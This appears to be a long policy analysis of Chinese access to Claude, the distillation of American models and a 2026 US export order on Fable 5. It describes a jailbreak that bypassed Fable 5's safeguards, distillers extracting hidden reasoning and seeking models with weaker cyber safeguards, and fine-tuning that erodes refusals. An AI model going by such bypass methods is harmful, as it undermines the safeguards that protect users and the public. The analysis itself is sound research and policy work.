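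Around the start of July 2026, the Financial Times reported that several large Chinese companies were still using Claude. Ant, a financial technology group, had given employees corporate accounts through its Singapore entity. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, ByteDance reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions but did not provide access itself. Other companies had accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries that used cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure.

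These routes exploited different weaknesses. A company account held in Singapore passes a location check, so Anthropic has to find out who owns the company. The ownership test doesn't apply to a ByteDance engineer's personal subscription, so Anthropic has to detect that the engineer is in China.

The report relied on unnamed people, including five ByteDance employees for the reimbursement scheme. It is good evidence that the practices existed, but it doesn't show how many employees took part or how much they used Claude. Anthropic has since acknowledged to investors, in general terms, that third parties have circumvented its controls, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). It did so in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, where it has a legal duty to be accurate.

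Anthropic responded by looking harder for signs that an account's real user is in China, and by acting against resellers. According to Free Press Journal, it told the Financial Times that its detection systems keep changing and that it works with partners to find and ban accounts. It has not published figures showing whether this has reduced Chinese use of Claude.

### OpenAI and Google in Singapore

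Anthropic also described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China. Days later, on July 10, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's two main competitors supplied advanced AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

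Singapore is a natural place for such sales because companies from both countries already operate there. Ang (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind opened applied AI labs in the city within about a year, while Tencent expanded its investment.

OpenAI defended its policy by saying that it can supervise these customers. It blocks direct access from China, but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its rules and detect distillation. It does not refuse access because of a company's origin alone, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, whom it suspected of distillation, and reported them to the US government.

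Google relies mainly on its terms of use, which forbid distillation. It sells in Hong Kong, which OpenAI does not serve. Google acknowledged that geographical limits alone cannot stop sophisticated users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026).

A Chinese company's Singapore office could therefore lose Claude and still buy GPT or Gemini under an ordinary contract. For most work, it would lose almost no capability. The ban mattered more to companies that particularly wanted Claude for programming, which may be why ByteDance and Ant went to such trouble to keep using it.

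### What American law forbids

The Singapore sales were legal. American export controls apply to particular companies and places, as The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains, and Singapore was not restricted for AI models. The Pentagon's list does not prohibit selling model access to the companies on it. The Chinese companies that used Claude through overseas units or staff subscriptions reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. But Zhang and colleagues consider resellers that serve customers in China to be in breach of both the providers' terms and Chinese rules on AI services.

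It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, concluded in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner who uses software on a remote server without receiving its code has not received an export. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated access to a model as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. The order covered only those two Anthropic models, so it did not affect sales of GPT or Gemini. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubt BIS has that power now.

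The law on chips is much stricter. According to Quartz (2026), BIS holds that companies have needed a licence since 2023 to supply advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. An Alibaba unit in Singapore might therefore need a licence to buy an Nvidia chip but not to pay for access to an American model running on the same kind of chip.

BIS has also tried a broader ownership test. It had found that companies on its blacklist, the Entity List, could keep creating new affiliates to obtain American technology, and that it had to list each affiliate separately. Its new rule, described in Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025), automatically covered any foreign affiliate at least 50% owned by listed companies. BIS introduced the rule less than four weeks after Anthropic's ban. The threshold is slightly stricter than Anthropic's because it includes joint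 ventures in which listed companies own exactly half.

The government's test lasted only six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Even if the test returned, it would probably not stop sales like those in Singapore, because the Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and BIS would still have to show that access to a model is an export.

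In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on remote access, but mainly for computing power. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The same rule removed the export-control category for AI model weights, which the government had already stopped enforcing.

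BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a measure on chips and servers. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for remote access without abolishing it. Selling a model's answers to a Chinese company in Singapore therefore still appears to be legal. Lawyers may disagree about whether a data centre can legally run a model largely for one Chinese customer, since this is close to renting out the computing power.

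### What buyers get from resellers

Companies and individuals who can't get an account may turn to resellers. Zhang and colleagues, who found that 11 of 24 resold endpoints failed an identity check, also looked at papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects they found that used language models through an API, 21 used at least one reseller, so the market was well established before Anthropic's ban.

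False alarms cannot explain 11 failures out of 24. When the researchers tested the identity check on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint in only 3% of trials.

A buyer may not notice a substitution in ordinary use. One reseller advertised OpenAI's GPT-4o mini but seemed to supply a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. When tested separately, the Qwen model answered 43% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 45% for the real GPT-4o mini, so a customer who tried a few science questions would probably not have noticed the difference. On competition mathematics, the Qwen model scored 3%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o mini.

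Access restrictions only partly explain why resellers substitute models. Four of the 11 failures involved models from DeepSeek, which Chinese customers can buy directly and cheaply. Some resellers apparently substitute models whenever they can get away with it, regardless of access restrictions, though the restrictions do bring them more customers.

The study did not test any Claude models, so it doesn't show how often buyers of resold Claude get something else. It also provides little evidence about a company like Ant, whose corporate accounts presumably connected to the real model.

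Unreliable resellers can also distort safety research. Zhang and colleagues tried jailbreaks on a Google model and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one jailbreak, the answers scored 0.90 through Google's API but about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher in China who tested the model through a reseller would have underestimated how well the jailbreak worked and might have reported that the model was safer than it was.

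### Cost to the excluded and visibility to the provider

Anthropic's ban makes Claude less useful to the companies it excludes. They can't safely build Claude into a product, because Anthropic may close their accounts at any time and they have no contract to rely on. The ban mostly adds risk rather than expense, since resold Claude in China is often far cheaper than the official service. A programmer who uses Claude to write code is affected much less, because the finished code keeps working after the account is closed.

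The ban also drives away the more law-abiding customers first. A Chinese-owned company with cautious lawyers will stop using Claude or sign a contract with OpenAI. The companies that keep using Claude are those willing to break Anthropic's terms, and they have a reason to hide who they are. If they spread their requests over seemingly unrelated accounts, Anthropic will find it harder to notice a worrying pattern.

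OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Alibaba of misuse in June 2026. OpenAI was supplying Alibaba's Singapore unit and could suspend users it knew to be affiliated with the company. Anthropic had banned Alibaba, and had to trace the activity through tens of thousands of accounts that it considered fraudulent. Both eventually identified Alibaba, so a ban does not prevent a provider from tracing misuse, but it makes the investigation harder.

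OpenAI's policy has an equally serious weakness. OpenAI knew who the customer was, but by the time it suspected distillation, Alibaba might already have collected the answers it wanted. Monitoring also can't show what a customer does with a finished program, so it offers little protection if the main danger is that Chinese companies will build military software with American models.

Anthropic's ban would probably hold back Chinese-owned companies more if OpenAI and Google adopted it too. At present, these companies can legally buy models of similar quality from those two providers, so the ban has a modest effect on their capability, while Anthropic loses sales and some visibility into them. A joint ban would remove that alternative, but it would also push more of these companies towards resellers and Chinese models, where no American provider would know who they were.

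## Training Chinese models on the answers of American ones

When an American provider closes a Chinese developer's account, the developer keeps the answers it has collected. It can train its own model on them, and nobody can withdraw what that model has learned. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused a growing number of Chinese developers of doing this secretly and on a huge scale. There is good evidence that it happened, but much less about how much it improved Chinese models.

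### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Distillation trains a "student" model so that its probabilities come to resemble those of a "teacher". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the classic method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). It relies on a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

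loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token w, q(w) is the student's, and Σ means adding up the results for all possible tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 2.30, or about 0.74. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to about 0.38.

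The small probabilities are useful too, because the student can learn from them that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Melbourne. Hinton and his co-authors therefore used a setting called temperature to flatten both models' probabilities before comparing them. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's 90%, 8% and 2% into about 69%, 21% and 10%, so the unlikely answers count for more.

A company can use this method on its own models or on open-weight ones whose licence allows it. It can also train the student on the teacher's inner activations, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). An outside customer normally gets only text from an API. The student then has to learn from the token that the teacher actually wrote:

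loss = −ln q(written token)

The developer adds this up over every token in the answer. If the developer has only the text and the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is 0.69, and the student learns nothing about how Sydney compares with Melbourne. If the developer asked the same question thousands of times, the average loss would return to about 0.74, because the teacher would sometimes write "Sydney". Text therefore gives the student the same information, but spread over many answers, and the developer has to pay for each one. But the text-only method also works when the two models split words into different tokens, as American and Chinese models generally do.

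The developer starts with a student model that it has already trained. It collects tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. It then checks the answers, for example by running code or verifying calculations, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest.

A developer can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The teacher can write the tasks or score the attempts. Because the student isn't copying answers, it could in principle become better than its teacher.

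### Which skills transfer

Distillation works best when the student model already has the knowledge that a skill requires. Training can then take very few examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a medium-sized Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition before this training and 15 afterwards. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics that Qwen had never seen, so they mainly taught it to work through a problem at length before answering.

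Training on another model's answers transfers facts much less well than style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge and reasoning showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The models' answers had become confident and well organised but no more accurate. The original models were weak, so a strong Chinese model would probably gain more from the same data.

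The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes that reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop, but that a developer with a record of a model's intermediate steps can train a smaller model to imitate them. This is why developers want reasoning most of all. American companies now hide most of their models' intermediate steps from customers and show a summary, or nothing.

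### Anthropic's account of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

MiniMax was responsible for most of the exchanges, over 13 million, which targeted programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered more subjects, including data analysis, images and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek made only about 150,000, but many were unusually valuable for training. It had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning and write out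 the reasoning behind finished answers. It also asked for harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

Anthropic could distinguish this from ordinary use by the pattern of requests. A single request for careful data analysis is innocent, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of coordinated accounts are not. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" about who was responsible, based on internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. For Moonshot, the technical details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, but Anthropic took a legal and commercial risk by naming the companies and gave different kinds of evidence for each.

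### How much text this was

Anthropic counted exchanges and did not give their length. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the three campaigns produced roughly 33 billion tokens:

- MiniMax: 13 million × 2,000 = 26 billion
- Moonshot: 3.4 million × 2,000 = 6.8 billion
- DeepSeek: 150,000 × 2,000 = 0.3 billion

DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain V3, its main model of late 2024. Pretraining is the initial training on ordinary text. All three campaigns together equal about 0.2% of those tokens, and DeepSeek's own campaign about 0.002%. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, the three campaigns would equal only about 1%.

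Developers use distilled answers mostly in the later stages of training, which need far less data than pretraining, so the comparison with pretraining is misleading. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples in the fine-tuning stage of V3. MiniMax collected almost nine times that many exchanges, and Moonshot more than twice that many. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, and the later stages teach it to apply that knowledge to a long programming task or a difficult proof.

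Exchange counts also overstate the amount of useful material. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to fix a bug, each repeating much of the earlier text. Thirteen million exchanges could therefore represent fewer than a million tasks, and a careful developer would discard many of those.

### What Chinese documents show

Much of the evidence for distillation comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported in November 2026 that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne carries the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

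In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had a cheaper OpenAI model translate the answers, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model further. At 2,000 tokens each, as assumed above, the examples total about 20 million tokens, which one person could collect in a few days. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

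In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide a programming problem, then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

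An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents on military uses found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. These researchers didn't need to buy anything directly from an American company, because groups can share saved answers like any other file.

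The papers show that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers consider it normal enough to publish. Most describe small models or narrow tasks, so they don't show how heavily the best Chinese models depend on it. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but its documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

### The accusations of September 2026

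The US government had been making similar accusations since spring. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) reported on an April 23 White House memo. In July the government accused Moonshot of secretly distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

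In September, Anthropic published far larger numbers. Its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. The table shows all of them except MiniMax and SenseTime. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their activity lasted the full three months.

| Developer | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
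| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

These five total about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have needed just over four hours to reach the 150,000 exchanges reported in February. Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, so actual growth was probably smaller.

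Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the results. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Customers who were impressed by Kimi in those days may have been reading Claude's answers. The practice also exposed customers' data to another company. One request that DeepSeek relayed contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

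OpenAI followed on September 30 with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it gave no hard evidence for this. Some support came from outside the accusing companies, in a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions. Its findings, covered in The Stack's *Stolen valor*, suggest that Moonshot, and possibly Z.ai, had obtained hidden reasoning from American models.

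The evidence for the claim about K3 is weaker than the evidence for the general accusation. TechRadar reports that the Trump administration said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable. But Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against its less capable Opus models, and says that most of the requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day period went to Opus. Moonshot also announced K3 on July 16, so exchanges from late July came too late to help it. K3 may well have learned from Claude, but the published evidence doesn't show that it was a copy of Fable.

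When American officials raised the practice at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials did not deny it. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but committed to nothing specific. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard practice begins. American developers are poorly placed to complain, since they trained their own models on other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But the Chinese developers are also accused of fraud involving false identities and stolen payment cards, which a permissive view of training data doesn't excuse.

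### How much distillation contributed

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main reason, American chip controls look more successful than the quality of Chinese models suggests. Anthropic also makes this argument. Chinese developers prefer to credit their own work.

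A proper test of how much the American answers help would be to train the same model twice with equal computing power, once with the answers and once without. No Chinese developer has published such a test for a leading model. DeepSeek described a similar but smaller test in its report on R1 (2025). It trained one medium-sized Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, and another on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, its own much larger model. The first scored 47% on the 2024 mathematics competition and the second scored 73%.

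That is a large benefit, and the distilled model was also much cheaper to train. But R1 scored 80%, and DeepSeek had to develop it by other means first. The experiment shows that distillation works very well for bringing a small model close to an existing large one. It doesn't show how much a developer gains when the student is already nearly as large and capable as its teacher. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it gives no figures. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any particular campaign.

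By early 2026, Anthropic had attributed nearly 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek. Yet two months later DeepSeek released V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models of its time. This is only weak evidence against the American official's claim, because DeepSeek may have collected more answers from OpenAI or gone undetected for longer. It does suggest that how a developer uses the answers matters more than how many it has.

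K3's strengths fit the idea that distillation helped with particular skills. The campaigns concentrated on programming and agents, and K3 took first place in front-end code but remained far behind on the hardest mathematics. However, Chinese developers also find most of their paying customers in programming, so they would have worked on it anyway.

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in overseas data centres were also decisive for K3's development, so the official's claim is probably too strong. Distillation can shorten the time it takes to reproduce a skill after an American model has demonstrated it, perhaps by months. It can't replace pretraining, and a developer without a strong model of its own would gain far less from the same answers.

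### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

American companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic searches its traffic for suspicious patterns, shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies, and has tightened checks on the types of account that distillers most often abused. OpenAI and Anthropic also try to keep their models' raw reasoning on their servers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a US Senate committee in April that such efforts had had "mixed success", because companies also want their products to be easy to use.

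By November, these efforts seemed to be having an effect. Z.ai missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

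The November 19 rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres is a separate cause. It can explain very little of Z.ai's failure to release a model in November, since most of the work should have been done by then. But it could still delay the rest of the training, and the same person said it might push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot's expected slowdown depends even more on chips. The time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 at around mid-2027. But Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that this would happen only if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents capacity abroad for training, while Z.ai has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips.

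The only delays so far linked to anti-distillation measures are about a month at Z.ai, which the measures only partly caused, and an unspecified slowdown at Moonshot. The longer delays in the headlines are forecasts about chips. Tencent, which is not one of the seven developers in Anthropic's report, also announced in November that its next model would be late. An analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blamed chip controls for the slowdown in China. So Chinese models can fall behind schedule without any crackdown on distillation. Large models are also often late for ordinary technical reasons, and people close to a delayed project may prefer to blame US policy.

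Both developers have found partial substitutes. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and says a new design lets the model perform like a much larger one. Moonshot has begun distilling Google and Meta models now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to copy. A provider that protects only its own models may mostly send distillers to a competitor. Protection would have a lasting effect only if every company with a model near the frontier offered something similar.

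### Whether safeguards survive

Distillation cannot transfer safeguards that are not part of the model. A student model trained on Claude's answers does not come with Anthropic's monitoring, screening or bans.

A student model can learn refusals like any other behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than before, because ChatGPT's answers had been polite and careful. But a student can learn to refuse only if its training data contain refusals. A developer that wants working code or solved problems will rarely ask questions that Claude refuses, and would probably discard a refusal as useless.

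Distillation can also weaken safeguards that the student already had. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took a small Llama 2 model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and trained it further on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions answered by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that the Llama model obeyed rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The model was small and old by 2026 standards, and a developer can repeat the safety training afterwards, but the experiment shows that safeguards may weaken even if nobody tries to remove them.

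Anthropic says that the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude do not transfer to a model distilled from it. It also reports that such a model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps across subjects. This is plausible, but Anthropic has not published the data, and the claim supports the measures it wants from governments. The claim also concerns only what the model inherits from Claude, while the safety of the finished product depends on whatever training and testing the Chinese developer adds.

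Zhipu's work before the release of GLM-5.3 provides one good example of safeguards limiting what a distiller could take. The company tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Fable's protections against cyber misuse spoiled the results. Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought those models' safeguards were weaker. Strict refusals can therefore keep some dangerous material out of a competitor's training data, as long as no equally useful model is easier to exploit.

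The defences also make safety research harder. Outside researchers study a model's reasoning to check whether the model is deceiving its users or cheating on a task, and a summary may leave out the passage they need. Anthropic has tightened verification for university accounts and security research programmes because distillers abused them, so honest researchers now face more checks too. A provider could give trusted researchers access to the full reasoning, but it would first have to verify their identities and employers.

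## The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government forbade Anthropic to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had spent the first half of the year trying to keep Chinese developers away from Claude, but the order went much further and also cut off people in France, Britain and Canada. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5, the version for the general public, returned on July 1. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, at first returned only to approved American organisations.

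### From a public rule to a private letter

The United States first put AI models under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would normally refuse one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes two large exemptions. Users in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, France and Canada, could generally receive the weights without a licence. The rule also did not cover open-weight models or any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Exempting those closed models makes sense because foreigners could download a more powerful open-weight model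 instead.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, and it promised a replacement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead controlled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a private letter, which contained neither exemption.

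BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed the Anthropic letter had no such review.

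Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first lets the Commerce Department temporarily control emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert said the department had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying it to all foreigners.

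BIS had long held that using software on a remote server is not an export. The government's position was also weak for foreigners inside the United States, where it relied on a "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil. People who use Fable 5 see only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that access is equivalent to release because a user can rebuild some of the model's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. But the same regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make releasing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make releasing a chatbot's answers one.

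In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) offers the government a better argument. An individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for, say, a cyberattack tool. This would support a ban on dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from safe ones. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

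### Eighteen days in June

The letter fit poorly with an executive order President Trump had signed ten days earlier, on June 2, which invited developers to show the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the scheme, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government, which had approved its release.

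Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted senior officials, though Kessler later insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns. Another told Politico that the order was a last resort after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* repeats that remark. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and wanted Fable 5 offline within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. All these people spoke anonymously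 and had a side to defend. Even by the government's account, the talks lasted only hours.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic had good reason not to guess at its users' nationality. Business customers faced a similar problem, because a Canadian employee might put an American company in breach by using sales software that automatically sent requests to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to identify all such software, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model.

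On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on the release of current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the specific terms remain secret, and Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal before the government reimposes controls.

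### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

Anthropic tried the tasks in Amazon's report on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even the small Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model from China, so a foreign intelligence service that wanted this ability could download it despite Lutnick's order.

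This is strong evidence about the tasks in the report, but not about everything the jailbreak might have unlocked. A prompt that gets the model to find simple flaws in one program might get it to find serious flaws in another that Kimi would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities.

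Anthropic's version is more convincing, though the company had far more to lose commercially. The government published no evidence for its claim. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. By June 15, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter supporting the company, and the number later passed 100.

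The best argument for the order is that officials could not know within a few hours how far the jailbreak went, and an answer can't be taken back once an attacker has it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* therefore defends stopping access first and settling the technical dispute afterwards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. If so, the government had few milder options left. But the officials' initial uncertainty justifies a pause of several days better than one of 18 days, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 stayed available.

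The order did, however, withhold something that other models could not fully replace, and critics overstated how closely GPT-5.5 matched it. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order did little for security because GPT-5.5 offered the same broad capability. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 reached the end in one attempt out of ten, and Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had shared in April, did so more often. But Amazon's report, as Anthropic describes it, did not show that the jailbreak gave anyone access to this additional capability.

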